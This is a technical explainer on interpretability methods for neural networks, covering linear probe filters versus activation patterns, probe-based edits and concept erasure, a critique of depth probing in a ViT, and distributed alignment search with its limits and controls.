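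A lime with $c = 0$ under a lamp with $n = 2$ has the state $(2, 2)$, and a lemon with $c = 1$ in the same place would have the state $(3, 2)$. Adding half of $w$ to the lime's state raises the probe's output by 1 and gives $(2.5, 1.5)$. The probe now outputs the value for a lemon, but this is the state for a lemon under a weaker lamp. If a later block uses $h_2$ to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, the edit affects that too, and the experimenter may attribute an effect of lighting to colour. If a later block uses $h_1$ alone to measure yellow, the edit has only half the effect it should.

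Projecting $w$ out fails in a different way. It replaces both numbers with their mean, $(h_1 + h_2)/2 = n + c/2$. The old probe then gives the same output for every image, but both numbers still rise with $c$, so a new probe trained on the edited states would predict the colour better than chance.

Haufe and colleagues call $w$ an extraction filter and $a$ an activation pattern. For a single linear probe, one gets the pattern from the filter with

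$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top \Sigma_h w}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the states. In the fruit example, $\Sigma_h w = (\sigma_c^2, 0)$, where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of $c$, and dividing by $w^\top \Sigma_h w = \sigma_c^2$ gives $(1, 0)$. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the numbers in the state are uncorrelated and vary equally. Otherwise they can differ a great deal. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes have different averages in the first channel only, but the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight. This raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92.

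One can also estimate the pattern directly with a regression that predicts the state from the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe, in contrast to the usual decoding probe. The regression can include several properties at once, so that the fruit and the lamp each get their own direction. The pattern still depends on the images. If the lemons in a dataset usually lie on wooden tables and the regression leaves out the table, the pattern for "yellow" will partly represent the wood.

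Measurements in language models suggest that the gap between a probe's filter and its pattern is large in practice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared filters and patterns for 150 probes in two models. The median cosine between them was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The patterns almost coincided with the difference between the average states of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99. They were also more stable than the filters when the probes were refitted on different subsets of the questions. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.99 for the patterns, but 0.82 and 0.84 for the filters.

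Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested what this means for edits. They used three language models and two properties, truthfulness and sentiment, and built a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for noise, like the filter, while a very large $\lambda$ gives $\Delta\mu$ itself. To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker scaled the edits so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best directions for editing lay closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best directions for reading did. For sentiment, however, a direction in between had a 27 to 56% stronger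 effect than $\Delta\mu$, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for reading and editing matched.

A ViT may behave differently, but checking is cheap, since it takes only the covariance of stored states. The swap is also easy to repair. One reads the difference with $w$ and writes it along $a$:

$$h' = h_b + \big(w \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, a$$

The formula for $a$ already ensures that $w \cdot a = 1$, so the probe's output changes by the right amount. With the lime as the base and a lemon under any lamp as the source, the result is the correct $(3, 2)$.

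### Boundaries and depth in ViT-B/16

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) reports the main test of probe-based edits on a ViT's spatial information. The model is a ViT-B/16 trained to classify images, with no spatial labels in training. Sanghavi trained probes on its patch tokens to predict whether a patch contains an object boundary and the patch's average distance from the camera. The boundary labels come from BSDS500, a set of photographs in which people have drawn the outlines, and the distances come from the indoor scenes of NYU Depth V2.

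For boundaries, the score is average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score about 0.34, the share of boundary patches in the test images. For depth, the score is the mean absolute error as a fraction of 10 metres, so 0.0875 means 87.5 cm.

| Layer | Boundary AP, trained ViT | Boundary AP, random weights | Depth error, trained ViT | Depth error, random weights |
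|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first block) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.1127 | 0.1195 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.0875 | 0.1111 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.0878 | 0.1094 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.0875 | 0.1122 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.0992 | 0.1091 |

The random-weight network is needed here because its boundary score climbs from 0.392 to about 0.60 within the first few blocks, so even untrained blocks make boundaries easier to decode. Training accounts for the remaining 0.23 at layer 5, but by layer 12 the two networks hardly differ. For depth, the trained ViT's error at layer 8 is 22% lower than the random network's. Sanghavi attributes the random network's performance on depth mainly to position, which a position-only baseline could confirm.

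Sanghavi's central claim is that the ViT builds a spatial hierarchy, with linear probes doing best on boundaries at layers 5 to 6 and on depth two to three layers later. The depth results hardly support this delay. The errors at layers 5 and 8 are both 0.0875, so they differ by less than a millimetre. Sanghavi also trained more flexible probes with one hidden layer, which showed no delay. They did best on boundaries at layers 6 to 7 and on depth at layer 6.

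In the study's first causal test, Sanghavi projected each depth probe's direction out of the states and measured the same probe's error again. The error rose by 49 to 165%, depending on the layer. Removing random directions changed the error by less than 1% at most reported layers, but by 9% at layer 0 and 1.6% at layer 6. Sanghavi concludes that the depth signal is concentrated in a single direction.

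But the error had to rise, whatever the ViT does with depth. Putting the edited state into the probe gives

$$w \cdot h' + b = w \cdot h - (\hat w \cdot h)(w \cdot \hat w) + b = b$$

because $w \cdot \hat w = \lVert w \rVert$, which makes the first two terms cancel. The probe now predicts the same depth $b$ for every patch of every photograph. Its error is the average gap between $b$ and the true depths, and any probe that used to beat the best constant guess must do worse.

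Removing the direction at layer 12 raised the error by 135%, although the patch tokens after block 12 have no effect on the predicted class. The error can therefore rise sharply even where the network does not use the information.

The same algebra undermines two of Sanghavi's other conclusions. Sanghavi takes the small increase in error at layer 6, 49%, as a sign that depth is spread over several directions there. But the error after the edit depends only on $b$ and the true depths, so it is lower at layer 6 because that probe's bias is closer to the typical depth. Sanghavi also removed the direction gradually and argues that the smooth rise in error counts against circularity. Removing a share $\alpha$ of the component makes the probe output $(1-\alpha)(w \cdot h) + b$, which moves linearly from the old prediction to $b$. The mean absolute error is therefore a convex function of $\alpha$,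 so once it starts to rise it keeps rising, for any probe on any network.

Random directions are a weak control for a similar reason. Removing a random unit vector $u$ changes the probe's output by $(w \cdot u)(u \cdot h)$. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between $w$ and a random vector is typically around $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so the output barely changes. Sanghavi writes in the discussion that this control "rules out circularity", but says under the limitations that the experiment shows only that the direction matters to the probe, and that a causal claim would need an intervention on the class logits. The stated limitation is correct, so the claim about circularity should be removed.

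Sanghavi's second intervention does run the rest of the network. For 20 pairs of images with very different depths, it swaps the component along the probe direction at one layer and measures how far the depth probes' predictions at later layers shift towards those for the other image. A value of 1 means a complete shift.

| Layer of the swap | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | At layer 12 |
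|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | – | – | 0.483 |

This experiment isn't circular, because the later blocks could have kept, amplified or erased the change. Sanghavi interprets the results as showing that each block partly overwrites the depth signal and recomputes it from the rest of the state. That may be right, but the numbers would also fall if the blocks preserved the change and the later probes had different weights. If the swap adds $\Delta\,\hat w_L$ at layer $L$ and later blocks leave it unchanged, the probe at layer $T$ shifts by $\Delta\,(w_T \cdot \hat w_L)$, which is small when the two probes point in different directions. Comparing the measured shift with this value would distinguish the two explanations.

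### Completeness and selectivity

An edit can fail by leaving some of the property behind or by damaging something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both. Completeness is how fully the edit has changed the target property, and selectivity is how well it has preserved other properties. (Work on control tasks uses "selectivity" for something else, the gap between a probe's scores on real and nonsense labels.)

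The edit's own probe cannot be used to evaluate the edit either, as the algebra above shows, so Canby and colleagues train separate validation probes on different data. Completeness measures how close a validation probe's output is to the edit's target. If the edit should set the subject of a sentence to plural, the target is full confidence in "plural", and completeness is 1 minus the distance from it. If the edit should remove the property, the target is equal probability for every value, and the distance is first divided by its largest possible value. For a property with two values, a validation probe that assigns 80% and 20% is 0.3 away from equal probabilities, and the largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is $1 - 0.3/0.5 = 0.4$. Selectivity compares the validation probe's output for another property before and after the edit. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective,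 so Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability.

They tested six edits on BERT, an early language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun nearest the gap ("keys"). Four of the six results for the last layer were:

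| Edit | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a value, with linear probes | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Sets a value, with a nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| INLP | Removes the property, with linear probes | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, with a linear projection | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the difference between them comes from how they edit the representation with those classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because nouns in English sentences always have a number. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives another possible sentence, but removing the number leaves a state that matches no real sentence, and a validation probe may give unreliable answers for it. Removing depth from a vision model's state has the same problem, because every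 chair in a photograph is at some distance from the camera. This is a good reason to prefer edits that change depth to another value over edits that remove it.

The most reliable edit also varied by layer in BERT, with nonlinear edits best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep, a linear edit, best in layers 10 to 12. A linear edit that works in a ViT's late layers may therefore work badly in its middle layers, where Sanghavi's depth probes do best.

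For removal, least-squares concept erasure is a better linear method than projecting out $w$. *LEACE* (2023) defines its goal, linear guardedness, as no linear classifier being able to beat a constant guess. This holds exactly when all classes have the same average state. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every state were replaced by its class average. If those averages are equal, the classifier would then receive the same input every time and could only give a constant answer.

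Equal averages also mean that no number in the state covaries with the labels. Of all the linear edits (plus a constant shift) that achieve this, LEACE changes the states least in mean square. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that covaries with the labels, and undoes the rescaling. For a single numerical property $y$ and an invertible covariance matrix, the formula simplifies to

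$$h' = h - \big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\, a, \qquad w = \Sigma_h^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(h, y)$$

where $\mu$ is the average state and $a$ is Haufe and colleagues' pattern for $w$. So LEACE reads along the best decoding direction and subtracts along the encoding direction. In the fruit example, the state becomes $(\bar c + n,\, n)$, where $\bar c$ is the average yellowness. The colour has gone and the lamp is intact, whereas projecting out $w$ failed on both counts.

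Sanghavi mentions LEACE as a remedy in case depth occupies several directions. But with one depth value per patch, LEACE removes only one direction, because there is only one vector of covariances. It helps because it picks a better direction and moves the states to their average instead of to zero. Removing more directions requires more labels. For example, one could sort the depths into five bands, and LEACE would then remove up to four directions. The theorem about linear classifiers would also apply, because it covers class labels and not continuous values.

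Even when a concept is linearly guarded, a ViT can still use a good deal of information about it, because the model's later blocks are not linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes guardedness over a whole dataset from guardedness within each class of the task. Suppose one number in the state is +1 for green apples and lemons and −1 for red apples and limes, with all four equally common. The number averages 0 for both green fruit and other fruit, so LEACE does not change it. But a later block that has already computed the fruit's shape can combine it with this number to determine the colour perfectly.

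Davies and Khakzar report that when researchers removed a property from an early layer of a language model, linear probes could often recover it from later layers. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the property at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Erasing more also raises the risk of damaging other information. SPLINCE, a later eraser, reduces one part of that risk by preserving the covariance between the state and the task label.

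### The missing test on class logits

Testing whether a ViT uses depth requires editing its patch tokens and measuring the effect on the class logits. The test needs a ViT-B/16 with a trained class head, and the edit has to come well before block 12 so that attention can still carry the change to the class token.

The test also requires a prediction, which could be based on object size. A soup bowl close to the camera and a bathtub farther away can cover the same image patches. If the network uses distance to judge size, making the object's patches seem farther away should raise the "bathtub" logit relative to "soup bowl", and making them seem closer should do the opposite. The gap between the logits for two classes of similar size, such as lemon and orange, should hardly change.

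The edit would measure depth with $w$ and change it along $a$, with changes no larger than those between real photographs. Fresh validation probes would be used to check that depth has changed by the intended amount and that brightness and boundaries have stayed the same. As a control, one could make equally large changes along the pattern for brightness. This is a stricter control than a random direction because ordinary images vary in brightness but may hardly vary along a random direction.

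Unchanged logits could still be misleading, because later blocks may undo a single edit before it affects the class. In Sanghavi's swaps at layer 8, the depth probe at layer 12 registered only 18% of the change. Repeating the edit after each block from 5 to 11 would reduce this risk. Sanghavi's 20 pairs would also be too few, since the prediction concerns particular classes and NYU Depth V2 consists of indoor scenes.

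If the logits do move as predicted, the experimenter still has to rule out properties that correlate with depth. For example, distant objects show less fine texture, and the pattern $a$ will contain some of that difference. Davies and Khakzar point out that when removing either of two properties has the same effect on the output, the intervention can't show which of them the network uses. The experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by choosing suitable images, such as pairs that differ in distance but have equally sharp texture.

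## Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

A linear probe finds a direction that predicts a property, and the experimenter then has to test whether moving the state along it changes the network's output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead searches directly for the part of a state that, when swapped between two inputs, changes the output as an explicit algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed DAS on a small network and a language model, but the mathematics does not depend on text. In a ViT, the state could be the 768 numbers of the class token after block 6.

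### Matching a network to an algorithm

The algorithm is a high-level causal model, like the one described earlier for the four fruits. Let the shape $S$ be 1 for lemons and limes and −1 for apples, and let the colour $C$ be 1 for green fruit and −1 for yellow or red fruit. Both depend on the image, and the class depends only on the two of them:

| | Green ($C = 1$) | Yellow or red ($C = -1$) |
|---|---|---|
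| Lemon shape ($S = 1$) | lime | lemon |
| Apple shape ($S = -1$) | green apple | red apple |

An alignment assigns each variable a part of the network's state and a function that translates the values of that part into values of the variable. The function for the output is obvious, since the class with the highest logit is the answer, but the experimenter has to find the functions for shape and colour.

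With an alignment in place, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has an exact formula. Let $A$ be the algorithm, $V$ one of its variables, $Z$ the part of the network aligned with $V$, and $P$ a set of pairs of base $b$ and source $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max F\big(b\,;\, Z \leftarrow Z(s)\big) = A\big(b\,;\, V \leftarrow V(s)\big)\Big]$$

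where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. When they agree for every input and every intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

A swap that fails to isolate the intended variable can still reach an IIA of 50%. Suppose all four fruits are equally common and the experimenter tries to swap shape. A swap that changes nothing gives the right answer whenever the two images have the same shape, which is half the time. A swap that replaces the entire state is right whenever their colours match, which is also half the time. Both swaps score zero on pairs that differ in both shape and colour, because the right answer is then a class that neither image belongs to.

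### Two properties in two neurons

Earlier work on causal abstraction assigned each variable its own group of neurons. That fails if the network spreads a variable over several neurons that also carry something else. The smallest example has two neurons, with shape along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and colour along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$:

$$h = S\,\frac{(1,\,1)}{\sqrt 2} + C\,\frac{(1,\,-1)}{\sqrt 2}$$

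The base is a lemon, with shape 1 and colour −1, so its state is (0, 1.41). The source is a green apple, with shape −1 and colour 1, so its state is (0, −1.41). The experimenter wants to transfer only the shape, which should turn the lemon into a red apple.

| What the experimenter swaps | New state | Shape | Colour | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1.41) | 1 | −1 | lemon |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 1.41) | 1 | −1 | lemon |
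| Neuron 2 | (0, −1.41) | −1 | 1 | green apple |
| The rotated coordinate for shape | (−1.41, 0) | −1 | −1 | red apple |

Neuron 1 is 0 in both images, so swapping it changes nothing. Swapping neuron 2 reproduces the source's entire state and changes both properties. Someone who tested only single neurons would conclude that the network does not represent shape separately. Over all 16 combinations of base and source, swapping either neuron alone gives the required state only in the four cases where base and source are the same fruit, while swapping the rotated coordinate gives it in all 16.

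The edit that produces the last row is the one DAS uses:

$$h' = h_{\mathrm{base}} + R^\top M R\,\big(h_{\mathrm{source}} - h_{\mathrm{base}}\big)$$

The matrix $R$ expresses a state in new, perpendicular coordinates, and $R^\top$ converts it back. The mask $M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each coordinate to keep. In the example, the rows of $R$ are the directions for shape and colour, and $M$ has a 1 for shape and a 0 for colour. The source minus the base is (0, −2.83), which becomes (−2, 2) in the new coordinates, so shape falls by 2 and colour rises by 2. The mask changes this to (−2, 0), rotating back gives (−1.41, −1.41), and adding that to the base gives (−1.41, 0). Researchers call $R$ a rotation, although it may also include a reflection, which doesn't affect the edit.

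If the mask selects a single coordinate, the formula is the same as the swap along a probe direction, with a row of $R$ in place of $\hat w$, and only the way of choosing the direction differs. The edit also shares a limitation with the probe swap, because it reads and writes along the same perpendicular axes. In the lamp example from the previous section, one later block might compute the fruit's colour as $h_1 - h_2$ while another computes the lamp as $h_2$. These directions are not perpendicular, so no rotation can give each its own coordinate. Swapping along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ transfers the fruit's colour correctly but also shifts the lamp reading by half the difference in colour.

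Geiger and colleagues illustrate why the choice of coordinates matters with a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the results and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. It gets all four cases right. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should give "true", but replacing the first neuron's value gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer "false". If the experimenter first undoes the rotation, the same swap gives 1.88 and the answer "true", so the original swap failed because of the coordinates in which it was made.

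### Training the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS finds it by gradient descent. The procedure for the shape of the fruit is as follows.

1. The experimenter freezes the network's weights, chooses a location such as the class token after block 6, and fixes the number $k$ of coordinates to swap.
2. For each training example, the experimenter draws a base image and a source image and uses the algorithm to compute the class that the swap should produce. With a lemon as the base and a green apple as the source, this counterfactual label is "red apple".
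3. The network processes both images up to the chosen location. The experimenter applies the edit with the current $R$, and the remaining blocks run on the edited state.
4. A cross-entropy loss compares the resulting class probabilities with the counterfactual label. The gradient passes back through the later blocks to $R$, and only $R$ changes. Standard software keeps it orthogonal at every step.
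5. After training, the experimenter measures the IIA on pairs of images that played no part in it.

In symbols, with $y^*(b,s)$ for the counterfactual label, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p\big(y^*(b,s) \,\big|\, b\,;\, h \leftarrow h'\big)$$

This loss only requires the swapped coordinates to change the output as a change of shape would, not to predict shape. DAS therefore gives evidence about what information the model uses, which a probe doesn't. But the search can also find any direction that changes the output correctly, including a dormant one that the model hardly uses on ordinary images.

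The last step is easy to neglect. The accuracies that Geiger and colleagues report come from the training pairs, and each is the best of three runs. The edit depends only on which $k$-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional state it replaces, and choosing that subspace takes $k(768-k)$ free parameters. For $k = 1$ that is 767, about the same as a linear probe. For $k = 256$ it is 131,072, enough that the rotation could overfit a few thousand pairs of photographs.

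Rotating several tokens together requires an even larger matrix. The 197 tokens of ViT-B/16 contain 151,296 numbers in total, so a matrix that rotates all of them at once would have about 23 billion entries. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues restricted their search in BERT to the class token. In a ViT, the same restriction will miss a variable that the patch tokens carry at the layer being searched.

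### A variable or its ingredients

The first test of DAS was the equality task described earlier, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solves the task perfectly, then compared three algorithms, all of which would solve it too. Chance is 0.50. With 16 neurons per layer and 8 coordinates per variable, DAS reached these accuracies:

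| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair is equal, and whether the second pair is | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

For the algorithm with two equalities, a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. The network's representations of the two equalities were separable, but neither corresponded to a set of whole neurons.

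Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found 256 coordinates of the class token in layer 9 that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues then held that rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the 256 coordinates to look for the identity of one of the words, which reached an IIA of 0.98. BERT had stored the two words separately in those coordinates, and the swap worked because moving both words also moves the relation between them. In the equality network, the corresponding test stayed at chance (0.51), so that network had already computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

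The same mistake is easy to make with image models. If swapping a set of coordinates turns an apple into a lemon, those coordinates may encode "lemon shape", or they may encode the outline and the skin texture as separate quantities that a later block combines. The IIA is 100% in both cases. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to write down the finer algorithm and test it too.

### Learning how many coordinates to swap

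Standard DAS leaves $k$ to the experimenter, who would have to repeat the training for every value worth trying. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replace that search with a soft mask. Their method, Boundless DAS, gives each variable a stretch of the rotated coordinates and learns where the stretch begins and ends. Coordinate $i$ takes the share

$$m_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{i - b_{\mathrm{start}}}{\beta}\right) \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b_{\mathrm{end}} - i}{\beta}\right)$$

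of its value from the source and the rest from the base. Because $m_i$ changes smoothly with the boundaries, gradient descent can move them while it trains the rotation. The temperature $\beta$ falls during training and makes the edges sharper. For a stretch from 0 to 40 and $\beta = 5$, coordinate 35 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 50 takes 12%. At $\beta = 0.5$ the shares are practically 100% and 0%. For the final evaluation Wu and colleagues round every share to 0 or 1, so that the edit is an ordinary DAS swap.

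They applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and asked it to answer "yes" only if a price lay between two given amounts. It answered 85% of the prompts correctly. Four algorithms that solve the task could explain its answers. The table gives the highest IIA at any layer and token, and the approximate IIA with a random rotation.

| What the model might compute on the way | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
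|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two bounds, kept together as one variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The IIA of 0.72 is only 0.12 above that of a random rotation, while the first two algorithms are 0.36 to 0.40 above their random baselines. Each of the four results is the maximum over the same choices of layer, token and training run, so the comparison is fair even if each maximum is somewhat inflated. In the runs that found a variable, it took up only 5 to 10% of the coordinates.

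Wu and colleagues also tested whether the alignment carries over to new prompts. They trained a rotation on the price range from $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range from $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. A similar test for the fruit classifier would be to train the rotation on lemons, limes and apples and apply it to peppers.

Other methods can select which part of a state to swap, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared several with DAS in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. DAS did best at locating causal variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. DAS had an advantage because it learns its directions from counterfactual pairs like those used for scoring, while sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels. MIB covers only language models, so the ranking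 may not hold for image classifiers.

### Training a vision network to match an algorithm

Interchange interventions were used in vision before DAS was, as a way to train networks. In interchange intervention training, the experimenter fixes the alignment in advance and adjusts the network's weights until the swaps work. DAS uses the same loss but freezes the network and adjusts the rotation.

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with a task called MNIST Pointer-Value Retrieval. Each image shows four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer: 0 to 3 refer to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The network has to name the digit in the position the pointer refers to. The test images show certain digits in positions where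 they never appear in the training images, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right.

The high-level model has a variable for each of the four digits. Geiger and colleagues aligned each variable with the matching quarter of the grid that ResNet-18 computes after its first pooling step. They then swapped quarters between images and trained the network to match the high-level model's answer after the same swap. In each of these updates, the weights below the swap receive one correction from the base's run and one from the source's.

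| Training | Test accuracy (%) | IIA on training data (%) | IIA on test data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| The same, with swaps only between matching quarters | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| The same swaps made on the images | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |

(The second row includes swaps between different quarters, for instance from the bottom left of one image to the top right of another.)

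The third and fourth rows suggest a simple reason for the very large gain in test accuracy. The gain disappears without swaps between different quarters. These swaps move a 2 from another quarter to the top right, a case otherwise missing from training. Swapping pieces of the images instead, without changing any internal state, achieves nearly the same accuracy, at 90.90%.

The network in the first row scored 88.80% without being trained to respect the alignment. Geiger and colleagues attribute the score to convolution, which keeps information near its place of origin. After the first pooling step of a standard ResNet-18, each position depends on a window of only 11 × 11 pixels, so swapping a quarter of the grid is nearly the same as swapping a quarter of the image. The network can hardly have recognised a digit by then, and later layers still have to identify the strokes. The alignment still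 satisfies the definition of a causal abstraction, because the strokes in a quarter can be translated into a digit.

This kind of training is designed to produce a high IIA, so a high IIA afterward is not evidence of what an ordinarily trained classifier does. Such networks are still useful for checking methods like DAS, because the experimenter knows where the variables ought to be.

### The flexibility objection

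DAS restricts the map from states to variables to a rotation. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't. It allows any reversible function $\phi$, which gives the more general edit

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big((I - M)\,\phi(h_{\mathrm{base}}) + M\,\phi(h_{\mathrm{source}})\big)$$

With $\phi(h) = Rh$, this is the DAS edit again. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if $\phi$ can be anything, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it.

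| Assumption | For an image classifier |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | True, since there are finitely many digital images of a given size |
| Different inputs give different states in every layer | Sutter and colleagues prove this for transformer language models with random weights, with probability 1 and apart from rounding |
| In every layer, some state leads to each possible output | Plausible if every class can win |
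| The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order and with a neuron to spare in each layer | Easy to satisfy for small algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Strictly, no real classifier does so on every image |

The proof constructs a map $\phi$ that does the algorithm's computation itself. Each image produces a unique state in the network, so $\phi$ can write a number identifying the image into every coordinate. Suppose the base is photograph 17, a lemon, and the source is photograph 4, a green apple. After the swap, the shape coordinate contains the number of photograph 4 and the others contain the number of photograph 17. These numbers are enough to determine the algorithm's answer, "red apple". The inverse map $\phi^{-1}$ then sends the swapped vector to a state from which the rest of the network outputs "red apple". The third assumption guarantees at least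 one such state, and because networks are continuous, there are infinitely many around it, so the map cannot run out of them. The network only computes the answer from that state, so it need not represent shape or colour anywhere.

A map like this is a gigantic lookup table, and the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn it from a limited number of pairs. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested trainable maps, using reversible neural networks for $\phi$. On the equality task, their rotations reproduced the earlier pattern, with accuracy falling sharply by the third layer. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the two equalities depended on the kind of map. The same class of maps reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

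Sutter and colleagues found starker results in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Only the two largest sizes learn the task, yet the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size when the maps were nonlinear. In the 410-million model, an eight-layer map reached nearly 100% IIA at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They also measure IIA on held-out pairs.

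In one condition, however, the IIA was low: when the people in the test sentences had names that never occurred in training. The map had evidently learned something about particular names, which a test with familiar names couldn't reveal.

### The case for rotations

If powerful maps can fit anything, a result is hard to interpret without knowing what the map could do. The limits of a rotation are fairly clear. The edited state is the base state plus part of the difference between the source and base states, and that part can't be longer than the whole difference. The edit can't act as a lookup table or move the state to an arbitrary point that happens to produce the right answer. If the output requires a nonlinear combination of shape and colour, the later blocks have to compute it.

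The Pythia results fit this argument. With rotations, the IIA came close to 100% only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards rotations, but they can't justify the intuition formally. They also note that with rotations, the IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn some of the task. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise accepting a trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity.

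Because of this restriction, DAS can miss variables. The previous section described a state in which one number is +1 for green apples and lemons and −1 for red apples and limes. Together with a second number for the shape, it determines the colour. Swapping the first number between a green apple and a lemon changes nothing, because both have +1, so the lemon stays yellow when it should turn into a lime. The swap transfers colour correctly only between fruits of the same shape, and no rotation of the two numbers gets every pair right. A simple nonlinear map that multiplies the two numbers would solve the problem. A low IIA from DAS is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

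DAS can handle a curved representation by swapping the linear subspace that contains it. For example, a network might arrange hues around a circle, as some language models do with the days of the week. The circle lies in a plane, so DAS only needs to swap two coordinates between inputs.

### Controls with random networks

Restricting the map makes it less able to produce structure that the network lacks, and a control experiment measures how much of that ability remains. As with linear probes, the experimenter repeats the training on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same number of coordinates and the same pairs. Any score above the floor in this copy comes from the map and from accidental structure in the random network.

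Geiger and colleagues ran such a control in the DAS paper, on random networks for the equality task. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise the IIA above the chance level of 50%. The IIA rose as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a wide layer has so many random directions that some will change the output in a useful way. A ViT's states are wide too, but so is its input, so how much DAS can extract from a random ViT has to be measured each time.

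Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in a randomly initialised version of the model behind Alpaca. Boundless DAS reached up to 69% accuracy, against 66% for always giving the most frequent answer. The coordinates it found made the model more likely to output "yes" or "no", but did not distinguish between them. With other labels, it found coordinates that had the same effect for "dog" and "give". The alignment's accuracy fell to 0% when they changed the prompts, and also when they applied it to a random model with another seed. In the trained Alpaca, the alignment held up when the prompts changed.

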